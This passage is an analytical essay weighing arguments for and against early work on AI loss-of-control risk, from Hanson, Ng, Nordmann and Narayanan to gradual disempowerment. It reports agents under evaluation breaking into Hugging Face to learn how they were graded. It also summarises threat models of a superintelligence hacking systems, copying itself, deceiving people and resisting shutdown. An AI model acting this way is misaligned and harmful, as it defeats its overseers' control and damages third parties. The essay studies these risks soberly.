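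Ord's estimates depend on when he made them. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave roughly human-level AI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers, so he expected most of the risk to lie 25 to 35 years ahead. His 2026 median estimate is only 12 years ahead, and researchers can now test their ideas on far more capable systems, so the case for postponing specific research is much weaker than it was. Ord had expected the best career advice to shift over the decades from movement-building to specialist technical work.

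### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson thinks that most of the work can wait. In 2017 he argued that the main reason for society to worry about AI risk is a scenario known as "foom", in which a small team finds a way to make its AI system improve so rapidly that within hours or months it is more powerful than the rest of the world put together. People would have little warning and no second chance, so they would have to prepare in advance. Hanson considers foom very unlikely. The only other motive he saw was a wish for the present generation to control all future ones, and he was not sure that was worth attempting.

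In a later post, *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson instead expects many competing suppliers to sell AI systems of similar ability, the systems to improve gradually, and people to deal with most problems as they appear. If an AI that schedules taxis stops sending them where passengers want to go, the firm notices and replaces it. He argues that owners already face the danger that managers or generals will stop obeying them, and that existing institutions usually cope. Most of the loss falls on the owner, and liability insurance can compensate bystanders. Hanson adds that people have usually controlled systems by knowing in detail how they work, so he would invest the money now and spend the larger sum on analysis once those details are available. He has no objection to small groups studying unlikely scenarios in the meantime.

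Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* with four reasons to hurry that don't require foom:

- Property rights may not protect people from AI systems that are far more capable than they are, even if many such systems exist.
- Making an AI share human values is an extra cost in both design and operation. If the first human-level systems lack those values, safer ones may never catch up.
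- AI systems may take over the economy gradually by their own standards but quickly by human ones, which would leave little time to solve the problem.
- Highly capable systems could manipulate what people believe and want, so that even someone whose property was secure might not be able to protect their own mind.

"Disjunctive" in the title means that any one of the four reasons would be enough. None is well established, but all would have to fail for Hanson's conclusion to follow. Dai's third reason is probably the hardest to answer by appealing to competition, because competition would push firms to hand over more work.

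In the discussion under the post, Hanson said that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, and much less on how many years they take. Other readers disputed this. One guessed that a software project's output is proportional to the time spent multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. If so, a job that takes 10 programmers ten years would take 100 programmers five years, and finishing it in two years would take 100,000. Another reader replied that if the solution is a single breakthrough that a small team could make, having many teams work independently would improve the odds roughly in proportion to their number. Nobody knows which description fits the control of AI, but Hanson's advice is much riskier if the logarithmic one does.

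Dai also doubted that saved money would buy much later. He thought the work already lacked talented people more than money, and that a researcher who stays out of the field today doesn't create an extra one for the future. He added that some of the safest approaches depend on solving philosophical problems that could take a century. Hanson doubted that solving such problems would help much.

Part of the disagreement was about when AGI would arrive. Hanson wrote in the same discussion that AGI was not "remotely close", and that he would happily bet against AI researcher Paul Christiano's estimate of a 15 percent chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years. Dai acknowledged that he knew of no really good argument that AGI would come within a few decades.

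Hanson's argument is weaker against work done now than against work done in 2017. He wanted to wait until people could see how AI systems carry out concrete tasks, and by late 2026 they can. His assumption that losses fall mainly on the owner also looks weaker after the summer of 2026, when AI models broke into other companies' systems. He could still answer that those break-ins were limited enough for liability law to handle, and that they call for ordinary security work more than research on systems that don't yet exist.

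### Earlier warnings about other technologies

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to use atomic energy with the means and knowledge then available was talking "moonshine". *Leo Szilard* (Bernstein, 1987) recounts that in the same month, September, the physicist Leó Szilárd was crossing a London street when he thought of a nuclear chain reaction that might one day produce an enormous explosion. This was five years before the discovery of fission and 12 years before the atomic bomb. Rutherford was right about the methods of 1933, but he could not infer from them what physicists would find next.

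Szilárd acted on the idea almost immediately, filing for a patent in 1934. He offered it to the British War Office, which turned it down, and then to the Admiralty, which accepted it in 1936 and agreed to keep it secret. Other physicists were unimpressed, with some reason, since the reactions he had in mind would not have worked. The Nuclear Museum notes that parts of the patent were scientifically wrong. Szilárd complained that many people would call action premature until it was too late to act.

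MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a study in which Grace asked how much Leó Szilárd had achieved. It is unclear whether he meant his patent on the nuclear chain reaction to keep the idea secret or to interest the military, and it did neither. In 1939 and 1940 he had more success in persuading physicists to withhold sensitive results. That effort largely ended when Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in France, refused to hold back a paper, and several governments started weapons programmes after it appeared. Szilárd probably slowed the German project somewhat, but the Germans were far behind for other reasons. He and Albert Einstein also alerted President Roosevelt in 1939, but the committee Roosevelt set up in response does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

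Szilárd's forecast was remarkably good, but he achieved most of what he did after fission was discovered in late 1938, when other physicists could see the danger for themselves. Ord's point about nearsightedness would predict this. Szilárd's early start may still have helped, since he had already thought about secrecy when the evidence arrived. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) considers the patent a reasonably good comparison for work on AI risk, because the danger was new, few scientists were worried and, as far as Szilárd could tell, the bomb was plausibly fifteen or more years away.

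People often cite the 1975 Asilomar conference as a success for early action. Biologists had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that this would create new pathogens, such as gut bacteria that cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked for a voluntary pause on certain experiments, and everyone seems to have complied. The conference attendees replaced the pause with safety guidelines, which the US National Institutes of Health made a condition of funding.

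*The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) found that the scientists at Asilomar were concerned with experiments that were already possible rather than with a distant risk. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, recalled that they spent little time on dangers more than five years away. The dangers they did consider turned out to be almost non-existent, and experts still disagree about whether they should have known that. The guidelines improved general laboratory safety and became looser as evidence came in, so the mistake did little harm.

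Grace also asked whether the guidelines would have worked if the danger had been real. Suppose organisms escape from a laboratory about once a month and better procedures halve the chance. If the organisms cause stomach aches, the procedures prevent half the harm. If the first escape would destroy civilisation, they delay the destruction by about a month. Any precaution against losing control of AI has the same problem if it only makes a disaster less frequent when even one would be too many.

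The warning about mirror life is a closer parallel in timing. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, but life on Earth almost always uses only one. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that bacteria built from the opposite forms might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Although they thought such bacteria were at least a decade away, they asked researchers not to try to make them and funders not to pay for attempts. Some of the scientists had previously worked towards making mirror cells. Stopping early meant giving up little, because no industry depended on mirror bacteria. Developers of advanced AI have far more to lose from a similar halt. It is also too soon to say whether the warning will work.

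### Early work on AI

Some of the work on AI risk from before 2020 is now old enough to judge. *Superintelligence Risk Project*, an outsider's review of the field, described MIRI's "agent foundations" as the approach most familiar to people in machine learning. This was mathematical research on how an ideally reliable agent would reason, and MIRI did it without knowing how real advanced systems would work. In December 2020 MIRI announced that a separate line of research, begun in 2017, had largely failed.

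Research on systems that already existed had more practical effect. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by showing people pairs of short clips and asking which behaviour they preferred. OpenAI later used a version of this method to make ChatGPT follow instructions. The method gave developers more influence over how their models behave, but it also made the models much easier to sell. Whether it has reduced the risk of losing control therefore depends partly on how much it sped up the development of more capable systems.

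Field-building seems to have gone well by its own standards. Ord recalls that when he met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to found. It now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their help. Ord also says many people working on the biggest risks have told him that his book *The Precipice* inspired them. He nearly didn't write it because he thought AGI might be too close. These successes fit his 2014 estimate that growth was the best use of early effort. However, he is judging projects that he and people he knows started, and a field's size is only indirect evidence that it has made anyone safer.

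## The case against acting on speculative futures

In early 2015, Andrew Ng compared working to prevent dangerous AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He had built AI systems at Google and was then at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview for Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said that AI that turned evil might be hundreds or even thousands of years away, and that with the problem so distant, "I don't know how to productively work on that."

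### What Ng's comparison claims

The remark about productive work is a separate claim from the forecast of a date, and Russell's point about long lead times doesn't address it. Someone in 1700 who foresaw air crashes could have started work two centuries early, but would still have had no wreckage to examine.

Ng based his forecast partly on machine translation. Programs had been trained on nearly all the texts that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated much worse than people. He inferred that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He may well have been right, but new algorithms don't have to take centuries to develop. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years after his forecast.

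By 2023 Ng had come to question how AI could cause extinction more than when it might. Responding to that year's public statement on extinction from AI, Ng (2023) wrote in *Existential Risk?* that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He respected some of the signatories, so he planned to ask people who took the risk seriously how it would happen.

He was firmer in 2026. In September he called the extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. In October he discussed an incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share code and AI models. NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) quotes him calling these "engineering problems to be solved". He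 compared AI to aviation, where engineers made aircraft safer by repeatedly finding and fixing faults.

So Ng now thinks people can work productively on controlling AI, and he names specific work he wants companies to do. He still rejects the claim that AI could wipe out humanity. His aviation comparison assumes that people will be able to investigate each failure afterward, as they were after the Hugging Face attack. Whether that is true in general depends on whether small failures come before large ones and have the same causes.

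Ng also thinks companies exaggerate the danger because doing so brings publicity, persuades investors that the technology is powerful, and encourages regulators to block free competing models. These motives are good reasons to check what the companies say. But many signatories of the 2023 statement were academics with no company to promote, and many people who say AI is safe also have a commercial interest because they sell it.

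### The foreshortened conditional

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a general case against treating remote technologies as present problems. He was writing about nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre, and about hopes that it would make people immortal or connect their minds to machines. He objected to ethical debate about technologies that depended on breakthroughs nobody had made, and he criticised enthusiasts and opponents alike. He did not object to debating cosmetic surgery or Viagra, which already existed.

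Nordmann's main complaint was about a habit of speech he called foreshortening the conditional. A speaker begins with "if this happens, then", and by the end of the sentence treats the "if" as settled. His clearest example concerns ageing. If people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. That is a fair question, but it implies nothing about what anyone should do today. In the foreshortened version, the speaker skips the question of whether the research can succeed and calls anyone who doubts that it will bring immortality within a relevant period complicit in murder.

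Speakers can drop the "if" in several ways. One is to extend a trend. The draft minutes of a workshop on brain implants recorded that paralysed patients could transmit 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, up from 2 bits in 2002, and that at a similar rate of progress communication might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020. Another way is to shift the burden of proof. Nordmann quoted Nick Bostrom's warning that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and thought Bostrom was treating uncertainty about whether something is impossible as a sufficient reason to take it seriously.

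Nordmann contrasted this with the response to global warming. People first made sure the trend was real, without assuming any scientific breakthrough, and then looked for ways to slow it. Saying that the Netherlands will be under water if warming continues raises the questions of whether it will continue and whether anyone can prevent it, and nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water.

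He also argued that ethical concern is a scarce resource. Ethicists were discussing machines that might one day read thoughts, but he thought they should focus instead on deep-brain stimulation, which doctors were already using. Its implanted electrodes relieve tremors and severe depression and can alter a patient's mood. Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, added that people who call for early reflection consider the consequences of being unprepared but overlook those of neglecting other questions.

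Nordmann argued that some questions about a radically changed world are unintelligible. People judge with values that come from the lives they have, so they have no basis for deciding whether a redesigned humanity would be better. Using their own values would be paternalistic towards people who may not share them, and deferring to whatever future people choose would mean giving up judging. He asks whether humanity would be better off with more people like Gandhi, or whether a crowd of Gandhis might start beating each other up. Enthusiasts for redesigning humanity avoid the difficulty by treating a person as a machine with separate settings, such as strength or memory, and asking only whether each could be higher.

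Nobody has stopped ageing, one of Nordmann's examples, but another has come closer. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University reported that an implant let a woman who could no longer speak intelligibly communicate at 62 words a minute, more than a third of the speed of ordinary conversation. The workshop's extrapolation was too optimistic but not absurd. Bostrom's warning looks even more reasonable, now that Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038. Nordmann was right that these speakers hadn't shown their futures to be likely, but calling those futures incredible was also a forecast, and he had little more evidence for it than they had for theirs.

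### A sentence about AI takeover

Nordmann's analysis applies to the claim that "If AI becomes smarter than us it will take over, so anyone who opposes a halt is gambling with every human life." The "if" obscures the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues set for loss of control: capability, propensity and access. A person can oppose a halt because they doubt any of these, and whoever makes the claim accuses them without addressing that doubt.

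Someone might say, "If companies keep giving AI agents internet access before they can reliably limit what the agents do, some agents will do serious damage." Like the sentence about the Netherlands, this one directs attention to things people can check now, such as how much access agents have and how often the limits fail.

Price's argument from high stakes is harder to classify. It keeps the "if" as a probability, which protects well against foreshortening as long as nobody drops the number later. But Price also expects those who dismiss the risk to show that it is small enough to ignore. Nordmann objected to the same move in a paper by Bostrom and Ord on enhancing human intelligence. He argued that people who want others to act should produce the evidence, as those worried about the climate had to. That is a reasonable demand to make of someone who wants to halt AI research, but less reasonable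 for someone proposing a study, since the study is meant to produce the evidence.

The unintelligibility argument is weak against concerns about loss of control. People can object to dying, or to being unable to switch off the system that runs the hospitals, without imagining being a different kind of creature. The argument is stronger against detailed plans for a society that people would share with superintelligent machines.

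Nordmann also allowed that some extrapolations are reasonable, and he suggested recognising them by whether the scenario is used to justify research that people are already funding. Superintelligence passes this test, because by 2026 several of the largest AI companies said openly that they were trying to build it, and investors were funding the work. He would still want critics to question the companies' present aims and promises instead of writing rules for the world that might follow.

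### Grey goo

Nanotechnology is a well-known case of premature alarm. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. If some escaped and could feed on living matter, they might turn the whole biosphere into more machines, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". Drexler calculated that a machine able to copy itself in 1,000 seconds would have more than 68 billion descendants after ten hours, and that within two days they would outweigh the Earth. The doubling is correct, since ten hours allows 36 doublings and 2³⁶ is about 68.7 billion. But the calculation assumes a machine that nobody knew how to build and leaves out what would limit its growth.

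In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, cited grey goo in a widely read *Wired* article that urged people to give up some lines of research. The British government then asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to review nanotechnology. Their 2004 report found no sign that anyone could make self-copying machines of this kind in the foreseeable future, and focused on whether nanoparticles already in production might be toxic. In the same year Drexler and a colleague argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-living replicators, and nobody has built one since.

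Nordmann and Rip don't mention grey goo, but they describe how such episodes do harm. Worry about the most futuristic visions can make all research in a field look suspect, while present developments go unquestioned. The toxicity of nanoparticles was a less exciting subject than the end of the biosphere, but it was a problem regulators could address.

The episode is stronger evidence against Joy's proposal than against studying the danger. The two academies' report took about a year, cost little and helped to calm the alarm. The comparison with AI is also limited, because hardly anyone had a reason to build a free-living replicator, whereas companies compete to make AI more capable and more independent. The Hugging Face attack showed that some AI agents already get round their operators' restrictions.

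### Roache's reply

In 2008 the philosopher Rebecca Roache defended speculation against Nordmann and other critics. She argued that avoiding speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical projects. She called the whole issue of speculation a red herring. In her view, ethicists and scientists should concentrate on maximising what is most valuable, whether or not the issue is current or likely to arise. She noted that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports preparing for a highly unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough.

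Roache's principle is a good answer to the argument from scarcity. If concern is scarce, people should direct it where it does the most good, which may sometimes be a remote scenario. But the principle doesn't favour remote scenarios, because the opportunity costs that Nordmann and Rip describe belong in the same calculation. All three could agree on the method and still disagree about where the effort should go.

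Roache set aside Nordmann's other two arguments because she thought neither made a compelling case against speculation by itself, and she doubted that the problem of unintelligibility existed at all. She is probably right about unintelligibility in the case of extinction, since people can say what would be lost. But foreshortening is a problem for her own approach. Anyone who weighs the value at stake needs a probability, and foreshortening inflates it without anyone noticing. If a speaker treats a 1 percent possibility as certain, its expected value comes out a hundred times too high. Roache's method therefore requires someone to estimate the scenario's actual probability first, and people dispute whether anyone can do that reliably.

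### Chances to intervene along the way

People might also hold off because they expect to have plenty of chances to act later. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made this argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in the magazine *Noema* in July 2023. Species have driven others extinct by competing with them for resources, by hunting or over-consuming them, or by changing their environment, and they argued that AI could do none of these at the time. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep people alive.

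That would change only if machines ran the whole economy, from mining to chipmaking. Richards and colleagues expected this to take a long time, partly because robotics was advancing more slowly than software. Each major step along the way would be a checkpoint where people could see the danger growing and intervene. Giving AI autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction and expanding the infrastructure that AI runs on would also be checkpoints.

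Their conclusion was narrower than their title. They supported some research on extinction risk and objected only to making that risk a global priority equal to climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They argued that governments can pass only a limited number of laws, and that society spends relatively little on deflecting asteroids even though large ones have struck before. The asteroid comparison supports low-cost monitoring at least as well as it supports inaction, since astronomers could respond to the asteroid 2024 YR4 because observatories were already watching the sky.

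Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) answered in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* by separating checkpoints before superintelligence from those after it, which they thought offered little protection. A superintelligence would by definition be much better than people at planning and persuasion. It might make money on financial markets, trick people into helping it, hack into systems it had no permission to use, and copy itself to many places. It might also become so entangled with power grids and banks that switching it off would cause widespread disruption.

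They found it more promising to intervene earlier, when people decide whether to build such a system. But people would have to recognise that a system was dangerous before they built it, and then cooperate to stop everyone from building it. AI models have shown abilities that were hard to predict, and methods for explaining a model's inner workings can give plausible but misleading results. Competition also rewards companies for playing down risks. No leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

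Swoboda and colleagues are more convincing about the early checkpoint than the later ones. Calling a system superintelligent is not evidence that it could get round any obstacle. Even with stolen passwords, it would still need a way to mine copper, and if it killed everyone before automating its supply chain, it would soon run out of parts. But it could pay or persuade people to build what it needed, and they might see nothing wrong. The checkpoints also mainly guard against extinction. In a passive loss of control, people could willingly pass every checkpoint, because handing over a little more work looks sensible each time.

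The number of checkpoints matters less than whether they fail independently. Suppose there are five, and each has an 80 percent chance of stopping a dangerous development. If they are independent, the chance that the development gets past all five is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125. But if a single cause, such as fear of falling behind a competitor, determines whether people ignore all of them or none, the chance is 1 in 5.

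Richards and colleagues expected red flags to signal when the danger was becoming more credible. The Hugging Face attack was arguably one. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown, but President Trump described fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax". Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed such warnings as "made up", according to NDTV Profit. People can see the same warning and disagree about whether it justifies any intervention.

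### What 81 papers left out

If critics like Nordmann are right, foreshortening should show up in academic work on AI catastrophe. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for the unstated assumptions in that work. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large databases of peer-reviewed research, for papers that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" or "human extinction", or that mentioned rogue or uncontrollable AI. They found 233 items, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 after checking the abstracts and 81 after closer reading. At least two of the three researchers read each of the 81.

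Bareis and colleagues found that calculated dates and probabilities were very common in the papers they studied. Several papers cited the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues. The philosopher Leonard Dung argued that AI would permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and another author gave a 5 percent chance of AGI within a few years. Other papers described a sudden leap that might come with almost no warning. They think such numbers make speculation seem precise and action seem necessary.

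Almost none of the papers discussed the material conditions for these futures, such as chips, data centres, investment and politics, and they tended to take growing capability for granted. The philosopher David Thorstad was an exception, arguing that the case for runaway growth in machine intelligence leaves out physical limits on hardware and the rising difficulty of research. Bareis and colleagues concluded that the futures in these papers were mostly too speculative for policymakers to prioritise.

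It is fair to criticize papers that never mention electricity or chips, because their scenarios depend on both. But the omission doesn't show that shortages of either will prevent those scenarios. The review describes its findings with words like "many" and "almost no" instead of counts, so it is hard to tell how common each fault was. Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that their databases miss some scientific views, and say that critical authors may publish elsewhere.

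People who worry about AI often publish their work as preprints, technical reports or blog posts, which a search limited to peer-reviewed papers leaves out. In August 2024, for example, the research group Epoch AI published a detailed analysis of whether power, chips and data would limit the growth of AI training up to 2030. Those are the constraints that Bareis and colleagues found missing. Their search, from September 2024, also misses everything researchers learned from the AI agents of 2025 and 2026. The review is good evidence about how academics argued up to 2024, but it can't settle how plausible loss of control is now.

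### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a case that relies much less on the future being unknowable. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in charge. They present this view as a description of AI today, a prediction for the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

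One argument distinguishes inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from getting people to adopt them. Methods can improve very quickly, but products and adoption take longer, especially where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars couldn't let them learn by crashing, so the cars needed more than two decades of testing and improvement.

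Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows why hospitals are cautious. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in real hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One signal it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly "predicting" sepsis that doctors were already treating.

Adoption also depends on how fast organisations can change. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but only for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. They expect AI's economic effects to arrive gradually, which would give people time to adapt.

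"AI as Normal Technology" recommends that governments address catastrophic risks by reducing uncertainty and building resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of failure. It opposes drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence, arguing that such measures would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and say they have not tried to put probabilities on it. Someone could accept their median and still give a 5 percent chance to something far worse, and Price's argument is about that 5 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is that resilience helps in most futures, while a halt helps only in some and is very harmful in the others.

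The Hugging Face attack more directly challenges the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which argued that risks come mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it, so slow adoption would limit the harm. OpenAI was still evaluating the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so the attack didn't depend on a hospital or bank adopting them. According to *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published by AI as Normal Technology in September 2026, hundreds of agents got access to the internet and broke in to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

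In that essay, Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between security specialists, who blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic precautions, and AI safety researchers, who saw evidence that agents would become harder to control. They think known methods would have prevented the attack, and they want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. But they write that controlling agents "is not a solved problem" and that control will keep pace with the agents' abilities only with enough investment in research, usable tools and better-run companies. In their 2025 essay, they had said that people could stay in control without technical breakthroughs or drastic policies. They remain cautiously optimistic, though they say new evidence has changed their views on safety. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan called existential threats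 a valid worry and said he was glad people were researching them, though he still expected AI's major effects to take decades.

Opponents of this case dispute its premises. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts very rapid progress, argues against the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that its progress faces strict speed limits, and that controlling AI systems is enough without also giving them the right goals. The two sides largely agree on research into controlling agents. They differ most about drastic restrictions, which make sense only if AI's dangers could arrive faster than institutions can adapt.

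Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown, according to a November 2026 report by TVW, a public affairs broadcaster in Washington State. He sees the biggest danger in "capture and centralized control of AI", because he expects AI to filter most of what people read and hear. This is also a prediction, but it starts from companies that already dominate the market. On this view, some precautions against loss of control could themselves be dangerous, because a safety rule that only the richest companies could afford to meet would concentrate control of AI in their hands.

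## The case that the scenario describes processes already under way

Nordmann wanted ethicists to study existing technology instead of futures that may never come. Some people who worry about losing control of AI accept this advice and think it supports them, arguing that the scenario describes things that are happening now and that calling it "merely hypothetical" makes those things harder to notice. For example, no AI takeover of the economy has happened, but someone who dismisses the idea as hypothetical may never ask how many decisions managers have already handed over to AI systems.

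People who say the scenario describes processes already under way can mean that it is a simplified model of a present problem, that present harms are building towards a catastrophe, or that corporations already behave like the scenario's runaway machine. Each claim needs different evidence.

### The paperclip maximiser

In the best-known scenario, which Nick Bostrom popularised in 2003, people give a superintelligent AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) writes that the AI might kill people to stop them switching it off, then turn their bodies into paperclips. She also describes an example that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig credit to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In it, an AI told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, takes over the Earth's resources to build computers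 for the job.

Both stories assume that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any final goal, so a very capable AI won't necessarily have sensible aims. They also assume that very different goals lead to the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources, so the AI can be dangerous without malice.

The paperclip story can be read as a model rather than a forecast, much as a physicist imagines a slope without friction but doesn't expect to find one. The story leaves out almost everything except a powerful system and a goal that omits most of what people care about. Nordmann accepts this use of improbable scenarios and objects only when people present them as foresight. He notes that philosophers take such scenarios "seriously enough to generate insights" without believing them, as Descartes did with his deceiving demon.

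Badly specified goals exist today. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) gives the example of social media feeds that companies tune to maximise "time spent" and "engagement". Both are poor substitutes for what users value, and the feeds end up promoting content that makes people angry.

But a feed can't stop engineers from changing it, whereas the paperclip story assumes an AI that can. Kasirzadeh points out that nothing in the story limits the AI's growing influence the way a shortage of prey limits the number of predators. The story is useful for showing what a badly chosen goal could lead to, but it isn't evidence that any system will become powerful enough to pursue one against everybody's wishes.

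### Harms that build up

Most discussion of existential risk from AI concerns what Kasirzadeh calls decisive risk, in which an abrupt event, usually caused by a superintelligence, destroys humanity or its prospects. She argues that people have neglected accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

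Her illustration, which doesn't require a superintelligence, is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and countries too busy with their own crises to cooperate drift into wars.

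Researchers have already documented milder forms of most of these harms, but not a collapse. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly Covid-19 became a global emergency. Covid is good evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent, since the world economy had regained its pre-pandemic size by the end of 2021.

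Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that could happen without a collapse or an AI system that seeks power. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. When they wrote, pay for labour had stayed at around 60 percent of US GDP for over a century. If AI can do most of this work better and more cheaply, firms that keep people in charge will lose to firms that don't, and institutions will have less reason to look after people. They compare this to states that are funded by oil revenue instead of taxes and are less answerable to their citizens.

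Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments responded by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. In the milder outcome they describe, people remain wealthy but have less and less say. In the worse one, they can't afford basic necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the worse outcome as a chain in which AI becomes more capable, companies use it widely, people lose their paid work, and eventually they can't afford to survive. Much of the protection would have to come late in the chain, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

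Kulveit and colleagues write that some of the incentives are present "even now". AI companies have a financial reason to oppose some regulation, and countries compete over AI research. These examples show that the pressures exist, but not that people have lost much influence so far. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If those teams win while their work reflects human values less well, important work could move away from what people want even though people still do part of it. The study also warns against treating every case of deferring to an AI as a loss of power.

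Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen make a more limited claim. They treat existing AI as a risk factor, meaning something that makes a catastrophe more likely, or harder to respond to, without being one itself. For example, recommendation algorithms may spread false claims about vaccines, so that fewer people cooperate in the next pandemic. Competition over AI may also increase tension between nuclear-armed states. These pathways have a firmer starting point than a story about superintelligence because they begin with systems that existed in 2022. But Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer them as a hypothesis, don't estimate how strong any link is, and say little about how AI might reduce the same dangers, so AI could raise or lower the overall risk.

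Accumulative risk is also broader than loss of control. If rivalry over AI contributed to a nuclear war, people might still have been able to direct, correct and stop every AI system involved. The slow handover that Kulveit and colleagues describe is much closer to loss of control, because it ends with people unable to overrule the systems that run their institutions.

### Corporations as runaway machines

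Leggett argues in *Feeding the Beast* that a dangerous superintelligence may already exist in the form of corporate capitalism. A market can count as a computer because it takes in supply and demand and works out how to allocate resources. Leggett thinks three features turn corporate markets into a maximising machine. Limited liability means that most shareholders care only about their return. Managers who put anything else first risk losing their jobs. Competition lets the companies with the highest returns attract more money and grow. The machine maximises only return on capital, and human welfare counts only where profit depends on it.

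Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* had already drawn the comparison in 2013. An essay in Common Dreams (2017) made the link to paperclips explicit, and noted that the inventors of the corporation only wanted to get investors to fund risky expeditions by limiting their losses. That December, the science fiction writer Charles Stross described corporations as a slow kind of AI that has existed for centuries. Another science fiction writer, Ted Chiang, quoted in The Liberati's *Tech and the future part two* (2026), said that Silicon Valley's picture of superintelligence is really one of "no-holds-barred capitalism".

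Chiang's remark and Leggett's argument support different conclusions. If technology executives imagine ruthless machines because their own industry is ruthless, that is a reason to doubt the scenario as a forecast about machines. Leggett, however, treats the resemblance as evidence that the threat is real and has already arrived.

The comparison shows that an organisation can pursue a narrow measure of success and resist correction, even if few of its members want to harm anyone. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. But many governments eventually restricted tobacco advertising and smoking in public places. Companies also depend on employees who can strike, resign or leak documents, and companies obstruct one another. If corporations count as superintelligent, people have lived alongside superintelligence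 for about four centuries.

By itself, the comparison is weak evidence about AI. It becomes more relevant when a corporation replaces its employees with AI, because the corporation loses some of the people who could have refused to do something harmful. This is a claim about real companies that people can investigate.

### A test of present conditions

In a footnote, Nordmann writes that people who foreshorten a conditional skip the "present conditions that alone decide" whether its "if" can come true. This suggests testing any scenario by listing the conditions its "if" depends on, working out what someone would observe today if each one held, and checking for it. Even a vivid scenario fails this test if it implies nothing that anyone could look for today.

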